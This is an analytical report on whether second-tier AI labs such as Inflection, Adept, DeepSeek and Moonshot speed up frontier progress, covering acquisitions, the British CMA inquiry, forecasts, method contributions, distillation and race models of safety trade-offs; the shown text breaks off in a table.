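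Amazon's best model, Ergo, came from that research group in December 2026. Amazon (2026) tested it on programming tasks from its own businesses that had been kept out of the training data. Ergo solved 65 per cent, more than any open-weight rival tested but 20 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Some of Adept's people may have contributed, since at least one of them was still leading research on training agents in February. Two and a half years after the deal, Amazon remains in the second tier.

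Of the three buyers, only Google was already at the frontier. In January 2026 Shazeer was co-leading Gemini, its main family of models, and De Freitas was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. If any of these deals sped up frontier progress, it was probably Google's. But Google had released Gemini 1.5, a model in GPT-4's class, six months before Shazeer returned, so his effect is impossible to separate from that of the people already there.

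### The British inquiry into Inflection

The CMA can review a merger only if two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct, and British law defines an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business. Microsoft argued that it had not acquired an enterprise. It said that individual employees had chosen to resign and accept new jobs, while Inflection kept its products and intellectual property and could do what it liked with them.

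The CMA judged Microsoft's deal with Inflection by its effect rather than its legal form. It considered the team and its shared know-how the core of the business, because AI products go out of date quickly unless people who understand them keep developing them. Nearly the whole team moved to Microsoft and continued developing consumer AI there, with a licence to use its earlier work. Microsoft could not have gained the same shared know-how by recruiting as many engineers one at a time. The CMA also noted that Inflection had agreed to waive its legal claims before Microsoft made the job offers, which made the hiring look much more like a single transaction.

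Inflection's British revenue was too small to qualify the deal for review, so the merged business also had to have at least 25 per cent of some market. The CMA measured share by visits to chatbot websites and counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's, because Microsoft's investment gave it influence over OpenAI. This put the combined share at between 60 and 70 per cent. Microsoft's own Copilot and Inflection's Pi each had no more than 5 per cent, so by this measure the CMA could not have reviewed the deal without counting ChatGPT.

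In September 2024 the CMA cleared the deal because Inflection had been such a weak competitor:

- **Usage.** In February 2024 Pi ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by British web visits, far behind even the ninth. Its share was flat while several rivals grew. The figures leave out visits through mobile apps, so they are only a rough guide.
- **Innovation.** Inflection had invested heavily in making Pi emotionally perceptive and believed it led the field in this. Competitors mostly knew little about Pi, and several said that other chatbots could do the same. The CMA concluded that Inflection "did not have any strong innovation capabilities compared to its competitors".
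- **Foundation models.** Inflection had only begun offering its underlying models to businesses. Potential customers told the CMA that nothing about them stood out.

Microsoft had an interest in portraying Inflection as unimportant, but the CMA also used evidence from competitors and from company documents written before the deal. Few of Microsoft's documents mentioned Inflection, although Microsoft regularly tracked other rivals in them. A merger inquiry is about customers' choices, so it could miss a lab with good ideas and few users. But the CMA did look for signs of unusual research ability, and the main one it found was that people in the industry thought highly of Inflection's engineers and leaders.

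A LessWrong post called Inflection a major AGI lab. Between late 2022 and mid-2023, internal documents from a company whose name the CMA redacted also occasionally described Inflection as a potential competitor in AGI. Later documents tended to stress how different Inflection was. Inflection's reputation was highest when it had plenty of money and had released very little.

### The labs that climbed

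Anthropic climbed furthest. It now has the highest-scoring model and pays most of its bills from sales.

xAI caught up faster. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and its first model, Grok-1, came out that November, well behind GPT-4. The company then built a very large data centre in Memphis, and by the end of 2024 it had almost as much compute as Anthropic. In July 2025 its Grok 4 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, about two years after the company started.

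xAI has not kept its place at the frontier. By the end of 2025 it had only about half of Anthropic's compute. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took it over in February 2026, and it now operates as SpaceXAI. Grok 4.6 brought it back near the top in August 2026, but only briefly. xAI's history shows that a new lab can reach the frontier within two years if its owner can pay for as much compute as the leaders have. None of the start-ups of 2026 is close to having that much.

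DeepSeek and Moonshot have never held the top score, but they have stayed fairly close with much less compute. At their closest, DeepSeek was about four months behind and Moonshot about two, although DeepSeek's gap has since widened. DeepSeek belongs to the founder of a Chinese hedge fund, so it avoided the fundraising that weakened Adept.

Albergotti argued in August 2024 that pursuing AGI took so much capital that only the world's biggest companies could attempt it. Anthropic's history partly supports this, since it relied on money from Amazon and Google before its sales grew rapidly. Moonshot fits the argument less well, at least if the aim is to stay within a few months of the leaders.

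### How much the record can tell a forecaster

The table sets each lab's resources at the time observers began to treat it as a contender against what happened later.

| Lab | Resources as a contender | Best position reached | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | $1.5 billion raised, 22,000 H100s planned (2023) | close to GPT-4 a year late, on its own tests | founders and most staff went to Microsoft |
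| Adept | $415 million raised (2023) | third among multimodal models, by its own ranking | founders went to Amazon, and most have since left |
| Character.AI | valuation of about $1 billion (2023) | third in British chatbot visits, February 2024 | founders went to Google; the product continues |
| Anthropic | $1.45 billion raised (2023) | first | leads the Artificial Analysis index |
| xAI | 203,000 H100-equivalents (end of 2024) | first, July 2025 | part of SpaceX, outside the top six in late October |
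| DeepSeek | a hedge fund's backing (2024) | 130 days behind with R1 | well behind on the newest index |
| Moonshot | about $1 billion raised in one round (2024) | 64 days behind at release | has the best open-weight model |

The labs that lasted had either growing sales or an owner able to keep funding them. Inflection had neither, and Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions to Pi were unlikely to cover the cost of developing Inflection's models. Funding alone doesn't explain which labs climbed and which broke up, since Inflection and Anthropic had almost the same amount and DeepSeek had no large funding round.

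Four successes in seven greatly overstates how often well-funded challengers succeed. The table includes xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot because they did well, and Inflection and Adept because their collapse made news. A lab that raised a few hundred million dollars, released an average model and slowly lost ground is much easier to forget. Mistral, a French developer, is a milder example of such a decline. One competitor told the CMA in 2024 that Mistral was among the five leading developers. Mistral is still releasing models, but its latest scored 39 on Amazon's private programming tasks, well behind Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

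A fairer sample has to come from a list drawn up before the results were known, and the CMA's decision contains one. The internal documents that occasionally treated Inflection as a rival in AGI mostly mentioned it alongside Adept, Anthropic, Character.AI, Midjourney and Stability. Midjourney and Stability are known for image generators, but the other four start-ups, including Inflection, were building general language models. Of those four, Anthropic reached the frontier, and the other three lost their founders within about three years of starting.

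One in four is a better starting estimate than four in seven, but still very uncertain. If the four cases were independent draws from the same population, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from below 1 per cent to about 81 per cent. Conditions have also changed. The leaders' chip fleets are far larger, so a start-up today has more to catch up with than Anthropic did in 2023, but open-weight models and published methods give it a better starting point.

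### FutureSearch's dates for six start-ups

FutureSearch has forecast when each of six new labs will first have a frontier model. For a lab that releases its models, this means a model in the top five on a recognised index. Each forecast is a range of dates from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so FutureSearch sees a one-in-ten chance that a lab will get there before its range begins.

| Start-up | First frontier model (median) | Range | Total capital by end of 2028 (median) |
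|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | $12.5 billion |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | $7.6 billion |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | $8.8 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never | $4.5 billion |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never | $6.5 billion |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never | $2.6 billion |

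Safe Superintelligence has the earliest date because it has the most money and priority access to new Nvidia chips, even though FutureSearch could identify only two former senior staff of the three largest labs there. Reflection is hiring fastest, but its first model was far behind and its main lease is easy to cancel. Thinking Machines has the largest chip order, and its business in customisable models could support it while it postpones its attempt at the frontier indefinitely. Ineffable and AMI Labs have late dates partly because they reject the usual approach, so existing tests may not measure their progress. FutureSearch expects Discovery Loop to automate research using other labs' models and thinks it may never train a leading model itself.

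FutureSearch cites acquisition as a main reason some of its ranges end in "never". That is sensible after 2024, but its forecasts are still generous. All six medians fall before July 2039, so FutureSearch gives each lab at least an even chance of reaching the top five by then, and its forecasts imply that at least three will succeed on average. It gives Safe Superintelligence a 90 per cent chance. A forecaster who started from a base rate of one success in four would expect one or two of the six to succeed, and would need a good reason to predict more.

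FutureSearch's forecast dates may be too late, though, for the labs that do succeed. xAI took about two years to reach the frontier and Anthropic about three, whereas FutureSearch's median for Safe Superintelligence is nearly seven years after its founding. Start-ups tend either to reach the frontier early, while investors are still enthusiastic, or to sell their team. The forecast should probably give each lab a lower overall chance of success, with more of that chance in the next few years.

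The forecasts also look different when taken together. FutureSearch gives Reflection a 25 per cent chance of a frontier model by September 2029, and by the same date four of the other labs each have at least a 10 per cent chance. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds by then would be:

1 − 0.75 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 51 per cent

The outcomes are not really independent, because all these labs would benefit if the leaders slowed down and suffer if the leaders sped up. If the outcomes moved together as closely as possible, the figure could be as low as 25 per cent. Either way, a new entrant at the frontier before 2030 is a serious possibility on FutureSearch's own numbers, even though every median is 2031 or later.

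### Is backing these labs a bet against superintelligence?

FutureSearch has predicted superhuman AI around 2031, and expects Anthropic or OpenAI to build it before any of these start-ups has a serious model. It therefore concludes that the start-ups' investors must doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development.

The dates support this argument better for AMI Labs and Ineffable than for Safe Superintelligence. Safe Superintelligence's median is April 2031, about the same as FutureSearch's date for superhuman AI, so an investor could accept both forecasts and still give the lab a reasonable chance of arriving in time. However, the lab's arrival and superhuman AI might not happen in the same future, since the lab would find it much harder to catch up with rivals whose AI was already doing their research. The medians for AMI Labs and Ineffable are at least five years later.

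The 3.3 per cent chance of success needed to justify Safe Superintelligence's valuation also leaves out what investors get back when a lab fails. The three deals of 2024 returned at least some of the investors' money, and two made them a profit. If a failed lab has an even chance of refunding its investors, the required chance of success falls to about 1.7 per cent. Refunds are less certain for larger sums, because a buyer would have to pay billions for perhaps 50 people. Such a price isn't out of the question, since Google paid $2.7 billion for two founders, some researchers and a licence.

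Several of the backers also own shares in both established labs and their challengers. Google has its own frontier lab and has invested in both Anthropic and Ineffable. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone. For companies like these, a stake in a start-up is insurance in case the leading approach stalls, and it can make sense even if they think that's unlikely. The British government's Sovereign AI fund, which also invested in Ineffable, may care more about having a strong lab in the country than about who reaches superintelligence first.

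The founders have different reasons. FutureSearch's description fits AMI Labs well, given LeCun's doubts about language models. David Silver, Ineffable's founder, is trying to build very capable AI that learns from its own experience instead of from human data, which he compares to a fossil fuel. He worked on a precedent, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which became stronger than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. If human writing limits what a language model can learn, a system without that limit could overtake the leaders even from a late start.

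Silver's method faces a difficulty because most useful work lacks the exact rules and clear winner that chess has. The leading labs also already combine human text with reinforcement learning, so his method has to be better than that combination. Ineffable has not yet published a model or a paper that would let outsiders judge whether it is.

Discovery Loop fits FutureSearch's description worst. It plans to automate research, so its backers are betting on, rather than against, AI speeding up its own development. The company could profit from stronger models whoever makes them, though its backers may be wrong about which company will benefit.

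Past challengers give little reason to hope that a small lab will reach the frontier with a different method. Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all reached or approached it by training large language models much as the leaders did. Predictions that such models would soon plateau have fared poorly so far. Albergotti called a plateau "a very real possibility" in August 2024, a few months after frontier progress had sped up.

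Adept is perhaps the most discouraging example, because its founders seem to have had the right idea, but the company ran out of money to pursue it and larger companies built the products. In 2022, Adept bet on agents that operate software the way a person does, before most of the industry took the idea seriously. Luan now says that Adept's technology and people "drive computer-use efforts at every major lab". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but these agents have become an important product for the leading labs.

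## Whether labs with less compute supply ideas that move the frontier

If David Luan is right that Adept's technology now drives the leading labs' work on computer use, Adept sped up frontier progress without ever reaching the frontier. Any second-tier lab could do the same, because a leading lab that adopts a better method can apply it with far more chips. Because such claims are easy to make, each one needs to name the method, show that it began at the second-tier lab, show that leading labs adopted it, and estimate how much compute it saved them.

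Researchers usually measure the compute a new method saves as its compute-equivalent gain. If a lab needs C operations to reach some level of performance with the old method and C/f with the new one, the gain is f. A gain of 2 is equivalent to doubling the compute. The new method speeds up the frontier only until the leading labs would have had it anyway, and outsiders rarely know when that would have been.

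### DeepSeek's methods

DeepSeek is the best test case because it publishes in detail and has a reputation for inventiveness. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) credits it with two notable inventions, a more efficient form of attention and a reinforcement-learning method.

In May 2024, DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA), which reduces the large amount of memory a language model needs for long texts. Attention lets each token draw on earlier ones, using sets of numbers called keys and values that the model keeps for every token. MLA stores these in compressed form and reconstructs them when needed. Most labs use an older Google method, grouped-query attention, which saves memory by making several parts of the network share keys and values. According to Raschka, sharing made the model worse in DeepSeek's own comparisons, while compression did not.

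MLA has spread widely, but apparently not to the leading labs. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* covers 101 open-weight models, 24 of which use MLA. Those 24 come from Chinese labs, France's Mistral, India's Sarvam and South Korea's Motif. The listed models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all use grouped-query attention, except for OpenAI's old GPT-2.

Those open models are weak evidence about the closed ones, partly because most are small and MLA seems worthwhile only above about 100 billion parameters. But Meta's 816-billion-parameter model of October 2026 also uses grouped-query attention, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, and size doesn't explain that choice. Meta chose not to use MLA, even though it had been public for more than two years.

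A later method, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, computes attention for each token over only a selection of earlier tokens, typically 2,048. Moonshot converted 24 layers of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, to this method, so that model depends partly on DeepSeek's work. Z.ai, Tencent, Baidu and Mistral use it too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports further savings. With a million tokens of text, it says, the larger new model needs 27 per cent of its predecessor's operations per token and 10 per cent of the memory for keys and values. The saving in operations is this large only for very long texts.

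These savings are mainly in running a model, which now matters for training as well. In reinforcement learning, labs can use most of their chip-time to generate practice attempts, as Reflection did for Beam. If generation takes 80 per cent of the chip-time and a new method halves that time, the whole stage takes 60 per cent as long, a speedup of about 1.7 times.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, made 8-bit training famous, but the method is older. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists its precursors, including a British study of 8-bit formats from 2022 and Microsoft's FP8-LM from October 2023. Inflection trained Inflection-2 partly in 8-bit a year before DeepSeek-V3. At the utilisation rates Patel and Nishball found, 8-bit arithmetic does up to 1.75 times as much work per chip-hour as 16-bit.

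DeepSeek has a better claim to having invented group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), its reinforcement-learning method. The model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. The earlier standard method trained a second network to predict how well an attempt should do, which GRPO doesn't need. But the bigger discovery was that reinforcement learning could teach models to reason at length, and OpenAI demonstrated that first with o1. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced o1's approach within about two weeks of its announcement, almost four months before DeepSeek published R1. If the rumour is true, Anthropic didn't need DeepSeek's method to train a reasoning model.

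OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders can't complete the third part of the test. These labs follow the academic literature and can try a published method with little effort, so they have probably adopted at least some of the details DeepSeek published, perhaps in altered form.

DeepSeek has also borrowed many ideas. Barnett found 17 pre-training innovations in DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had developed five of them, including one that was a check on a method from OpenAI. *DeepSeek-V4* cites Thinking Machines for on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from stronger models' judgements of its own attempts. Thinking Machines has therefore had some influence on another lab, though DeepSeek also cites an earlier paper on the idea.

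### What Inflection and Adept contributed

Inflection published test scores but very little about its methods. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and none came from Inflection or Adept. The catalogue covers only those two open-weight models, so it can't show what OpenAI or Google borrowed, but its result is consistent with the British merger inquiry's finding of no strong innovation capabilities at Inflection.

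Adept published more, including Fuyu, a small 2023 model that fed pieces of an image straight into the language model, without the separate image-processing network that most such models used. Google and OpenAI reveal too little about their multimodal models for outsiders to tell whether they do the same. Adept's more important idea was the agent that operates software, although OpenAI had already trained a model in 2021 to search the web and read pages. The evidence that leading labs took this idea from Adept comes mostly from Luan's own statements.

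| Method | Began at the challenger? | Taken up by leaders? | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLA | yes | not in their open models | mostly memory |
| DeepSeek-V4's attention | yes | unknown | 3.7-fold per token at a million tokens |
| 8-bit training | no | unknown | up to 1.75-fold in chip-time |
| GRPO | yes | unknown | cost of a second network |
| Adept's software agents | partly | yes, by its founder's account | not measurable in compute |

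Several founders of the earlier challengers had contributed much larger ideas before they left Google and DeepMind. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar of Adept and Noam Shazeer of Character.AI co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Karén Simonyan of Inflection and Erich Elsen of Adept helped write DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, which worked out how to divide compute between a bigger network and more training text. None of the three start-ups is known for a discovery of that size. This is a reason for caution about today's start-ups, whose investors also rely heavily on the founders' earlier work.

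Ideas can also spread when people change jobs. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to track AI workers moving between 16,000 American firms. Firms became more productive when they hired AI workers from elsewhere, and the effect was two to three times as large as for other information technology. It was strongest when the workers came from "flat and lean" organisations, a description that fits most start-ups. Microsoft, Amazon and Google may therefore have learned more from their licence-and-hire deals than published papers show. But most of the 16,000 firms were ordinary businesses, and a method that is new to them may already be known at Google.

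Ideas can also spread between labs without staff changing jobs. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes Silicon Valley researchers chatting with friends after work about their labs' latest technical secrets. Chinese labs share ideas more openly, by publishing them and building on each other's models.

### How much compute a discovery takes

A lack of compute would not have kept second-tier labs from making many of the 36 innovations Barnett studied. He added up the operations in the experiments that each innovation's original paper reported. Researchers could have made half of the discoveries with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Half, though not necessarily the same half, needed no more hardware than eight H100s.

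The Transformer's experiments took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in 28 hours at 40 per cent utilisation. The experiments for multi-head latent attention (MLA) took 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP, which the 3,584 H100s that Inflection had in June 2023 could perform in about 30 hours at the same utilisation. A lack of chips therefore can't explain why Inflection didn't find something similar.

The compute needed per discovery grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the quarter of methods that needed almost none. If that trend continues, the median discovery will take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. If Reflection's leased chips equal about 46,000 H100s, they could do that much computation in 15 hours at 40 per cent utilisation, or in about two days at the rate of the Beam run.

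These totals cover only published experiments. Failed attempts and later tests at full scale may take far more, and the catalogue omits work that closed labs kept secret. Automated research could lower the cost again. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) describes a system that searches for new training methods. A complete search for better pre-training took thousands of GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, a 5,000-hour search would cost $15,000. A start-up could afford that, but a leading lab could run thousands of such searches.

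It may be harder to learn whether a discovery still works at a much larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the type of network it replaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. By extrapolation, they attribute 88 per cent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and Chinchilla. The extrapolation is long, since their largest network had only 29 million parameters.

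If the most valuable ideas work this way, a small lab that finds one gains less from it than a leader that copies it. The small lab's tests may not show how good the idea is. This weakens the case for investing in a small lab for its methods, but increases the lab's possible effect on the frontier.

### How much of frontier performance comes from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much methods matter compared with compute. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They then fitted this equation:

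ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score after a correction for guessing, and c is the training compute. The left-hand side, called the log-odds, stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where scores move slowly. δ depends on which of three periods the model came out in, so it captures progress that all developers share. ν is specific to the developer, ε is specific to the individual model, and β₀ is a constant.

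The estimate of β is 0.79, so a tenfold increase in compute would take a model from 50 to 69 per cent. Dividing another effect by β gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. Shared progress between the first period and the last added 0.69 to the log-odds, so at the start of 2023 it would have taken about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)) to match a late-2024 model.

Differences between developers were even larger. The most efficient needed up to 61 times less compute than typical small developers to reach the same score. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. Across all the models, compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in scores, and 47 per cent was specific to individual models.

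Compute mattered much more at the top. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30 per cent, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85 per cent. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between them. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's to compute, and summarise this as 80 to 90 per cent at the frontier. The score rose by 2.5 in log-odds. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency for an OpenAI model subtracted 1.3.

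The compute figures behind this result are doubtful. For GPT-4.5, the study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Based on Epoch AI's power estimate, OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2024 would have needed 300 days at 40 per cent utilisation to complete such a run. The model came out in February 2025, so the figure is almost certainly too high. If it is ten times too high and β stays the same, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1, which is still by far the largest of any factor.

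The study's compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 is a more serious problem. It is 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, which is what the usual formula gives when all 671 billion of the model's parameters are counted. Only 37 billion are active for any one token, so the true figure is about 18 times lower. Mertens and colleagues also ran their analysis without the outside estimates for closed models, and in that version DeepSeek-V3 is the best model of the last period. Compute then accounts for 1.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds. With the corrected figure and the same β, it would account for only about 0.5, and better methods and data would explain the rest.

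These figures are rough, because a full correction would also change β. They suggest that 80 to 90 per cent is too high and that DeepSeek, which the study ranks as the least efficient of the ten main developers, should rank higher.

The study also relies mainly on one test, although repeating the analysis with a mathematics test gave similar results, with compute explaining about three quarters of performance at the top. Its data stop in March 2025. They exclude reasoning models such as o1 and don't record the extra compute those models use when they run. With ten of these models included, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

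The equation also doesn't identify who discovered the shared methods. The 7.5-fold gain includes contributions from Google, Meta, universities and DeepSeek, so it is a rough upper limit on what second-tier labs added to shared progress in those two years.

### Distillation

Some of what Mertens and colleagues count as a developer's skill comes from the compute used to train another model. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Doing this well takes skill, but someone also has to pay for the teacher. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the study's example of a small, efficient model, by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate it. The compute figure for Minitron leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Microsoft, whose models come out about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, trained its Phi models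 partly on text generated by OpenAI's models.

Distillation is probably the cheapest way for a challenger to catch up. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens this way, while DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models. R1 itself scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6 per cent, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9 per cent.

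Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. Lambert thinks that constant distillation explains much of how open-weight labs have kept up, but that it matters less now that models learn more from their own practice. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that even a change in the rules on distillation wouldn't decide the size of the gap.

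Whatever its size, the saving from distillation does little to raise the best capability in the world, because a distilled model brings more people close to what the teacher could already do. A leader can also prevent others from distilling its strongest model by keeping it private. To move the frontier, a challenger has to add something the teacher lacked or publish a method that a leader can use.

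### Would small budgets converge on the frontier?

Catching up might become so easy that the leaders' extra compute hardly matters. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even a developer with a fixed budget will approach the performance of the best models. They compare two developers that start with $1,000 of training compute. One never spends more, and the other increases its spending 3.57-fold every year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. The gap in prediction error after t years is:

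gap = A[C₀(1.4 × 2.8)^t]^−α − A[C₀(1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57)^t]^−α

C₀ is the starting compute, and A and α come from the Chinchilla paper's scaling law. With α at 0.155, the gap peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it is 0.09, even though the richer developer is then using over 300,000 times as much compute. Both developers' errors are approaching the same floor, so extra compute reduces them less and less.

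Data on real models give this argument mixed support. Gundlach and colleagues used data from Artificial Analysis and found that cheap models converged on the best ones when models were grouped by the price of using them. When models were grouped by size, the gap was constant or growing.

The argument also depends on the poorer developer getting every improvement in methods. Somebody has to discover those improvements and let them spread, and a secretive leader could slow the convergence considerably. Even with perfect sharing, the poorer developer's lag grows by about 11 months every year, although the gap in error closes. At the paper's growth rates, the poorer developer takes 9.7 years to reach the level the richer one reaches in five, and more than 19 years to reach the level the richer one reaches in ten. DeepSeek and Moonshot have stayed within months of the leaders, probably because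 their budgets have grown too.

Members of the same group later found that the conclusion depends on the measure of capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure rises extremely slowly with compute, C (more slowly than log log C, for measures that behave smoothly).

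Measuring models by the length of task they can finish puts no upper limit on their scores. If a model fails each step independently with probability ε, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. Suppose a leader fails 0.1 per cent of steps and a challenger fails 1 per cent. Their success rates per step differ by less than one percentage point, but the leader can manage tasks of about 690 steps and the challenger only 69. If both then cut their errors tenfold, their success rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the task lengths rise to 6,900 and 690 steps.

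The right measure depends on the use. A model that is nearly always right is good enough for drafting a routine letter, and many labs will be able to supply one. Research projects that run for weeks depend much more on the length of task a model can finish. A challenger can be close behind the leaders on a test scored from 0 to 100 and still be far from matching them on these long projects, which probably matter more for transformative AI.

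## How challengers affect the leaders' speed through rivalry, chips and staff

A second-tier lab can also change the pace of frontier progress without contributing methods, by making the leaders hurry or by taking chips and researchers the leaders want. For more than forty years, economists have studied how rivalry affects the speed of research, and in many of their models the effect depends on how close the rival is to the leader.

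### Close and distant rivals

In a patent race, firms pay for research every month and only the first to finish wins the prize. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) studies races between two firms that would both lose money if neither ever gave up. Suppose one firm started slightly earlier and can always stay ahead. It will be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a competitor, and the follower must then give up. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower drops out at the start, even though it might have made the discovery first by luck.

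The outcome changes if the follower can overtake the leader, either by finishing the first stage of a two-stage project first or by catching up before the leader notices how much the follower is spending. In these races, firms compete hard while they are nearly level, and a firm that falls far enough behind drops out. Overtaking is a realistic possibility for AI labs because they keep much of their research secret and sometimes surprise each other.

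Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap shrinks. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found that both firms speed up if the follower catches up. If AI labs behave this way, Moonshot, which is two months behind, puts much more pressure on the leaders than Reflection, which is nearly eleven months behind.

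Laboratory experiments give these models mixed support. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that players made the most effort when they were tied. But in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, a direct test of Harris and Vickers' model, leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. Investment mostly did not vary with the gap in the way the model predicts.

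Company data suggest that more competition helps innovation only up to a point. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, compared 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were, and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation rose with competition until margins fell to about 5 per cent, then declined. The pattern was similar when they relied on changes in competition caused by privatisations, trade reforms and merger rulings, which had little to do with how innovative an industry was.

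Their explanation is that firms level with each other innovate to escape competition, while firms that are behind expect to earn less from catching up and so innovate less. None of the 17 industries was much like frontier AI, and patents are a poor measure of what AI labs discover. But if the explanation applies to AI, the three leaders already give each other strong reasons to hurry, and a distant fourth lab adds little to that pressure.

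### More competitors and less caution

A lab can also gain speed by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much the teams would dislike a rival's success, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

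If the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut its safety until the runner-up has no reason to undercut it. Its safety is then:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

Here Δ is the gap in capability between the top two teams. When μ and e both equal 1, the average gap with two teams is one third, and the chance of disaster is 67 per cent. With five teams, the average gap falls to one sixth, and the chance of disaster rises to 83 per cent.

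The formula doesn't include the third team's position. More teams make the race more dangerous only because someone is more likely to be close to the winner, so a second-tier lab would matter in this model only if it had a chance of becoming the runner-up. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams reduce the danger, because a weak team that has to take risks is less likely to win.

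Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) argue in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed and less into safety, so the industry as a whole goes faster. If they are right, a challenger could speed up the race even if all its chips came from a leader. The result is less convincing if a frontier model needs one very large cluster, since several small labs could then spend more on speed in total without any reaching the frontier sooner.

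### How much faster with a fourth lab?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to quantify the effect of adding a lab. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5 per cent of its compute for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. Reaching the end of the period earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but increases the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab's profits.

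A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the risk by at least a certain amount, which Gan calls the hurdle:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, and r, the rate at which they discount future profits, is 0.25 per cent a month. κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. A higher hurdle means a faster race. With three labs, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5, so the hurdle is 8.3 per cent a month. If one rule bound all the labs, they would ignore the prize, since one of them would win it anyway, and the hurdle would fall to 0.25 per cent.

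| Number of labs | Hurdle, % a month | Compute spent on capability | Length of the period | Hurdle if each lab adds its own risk, % a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 8.3 |
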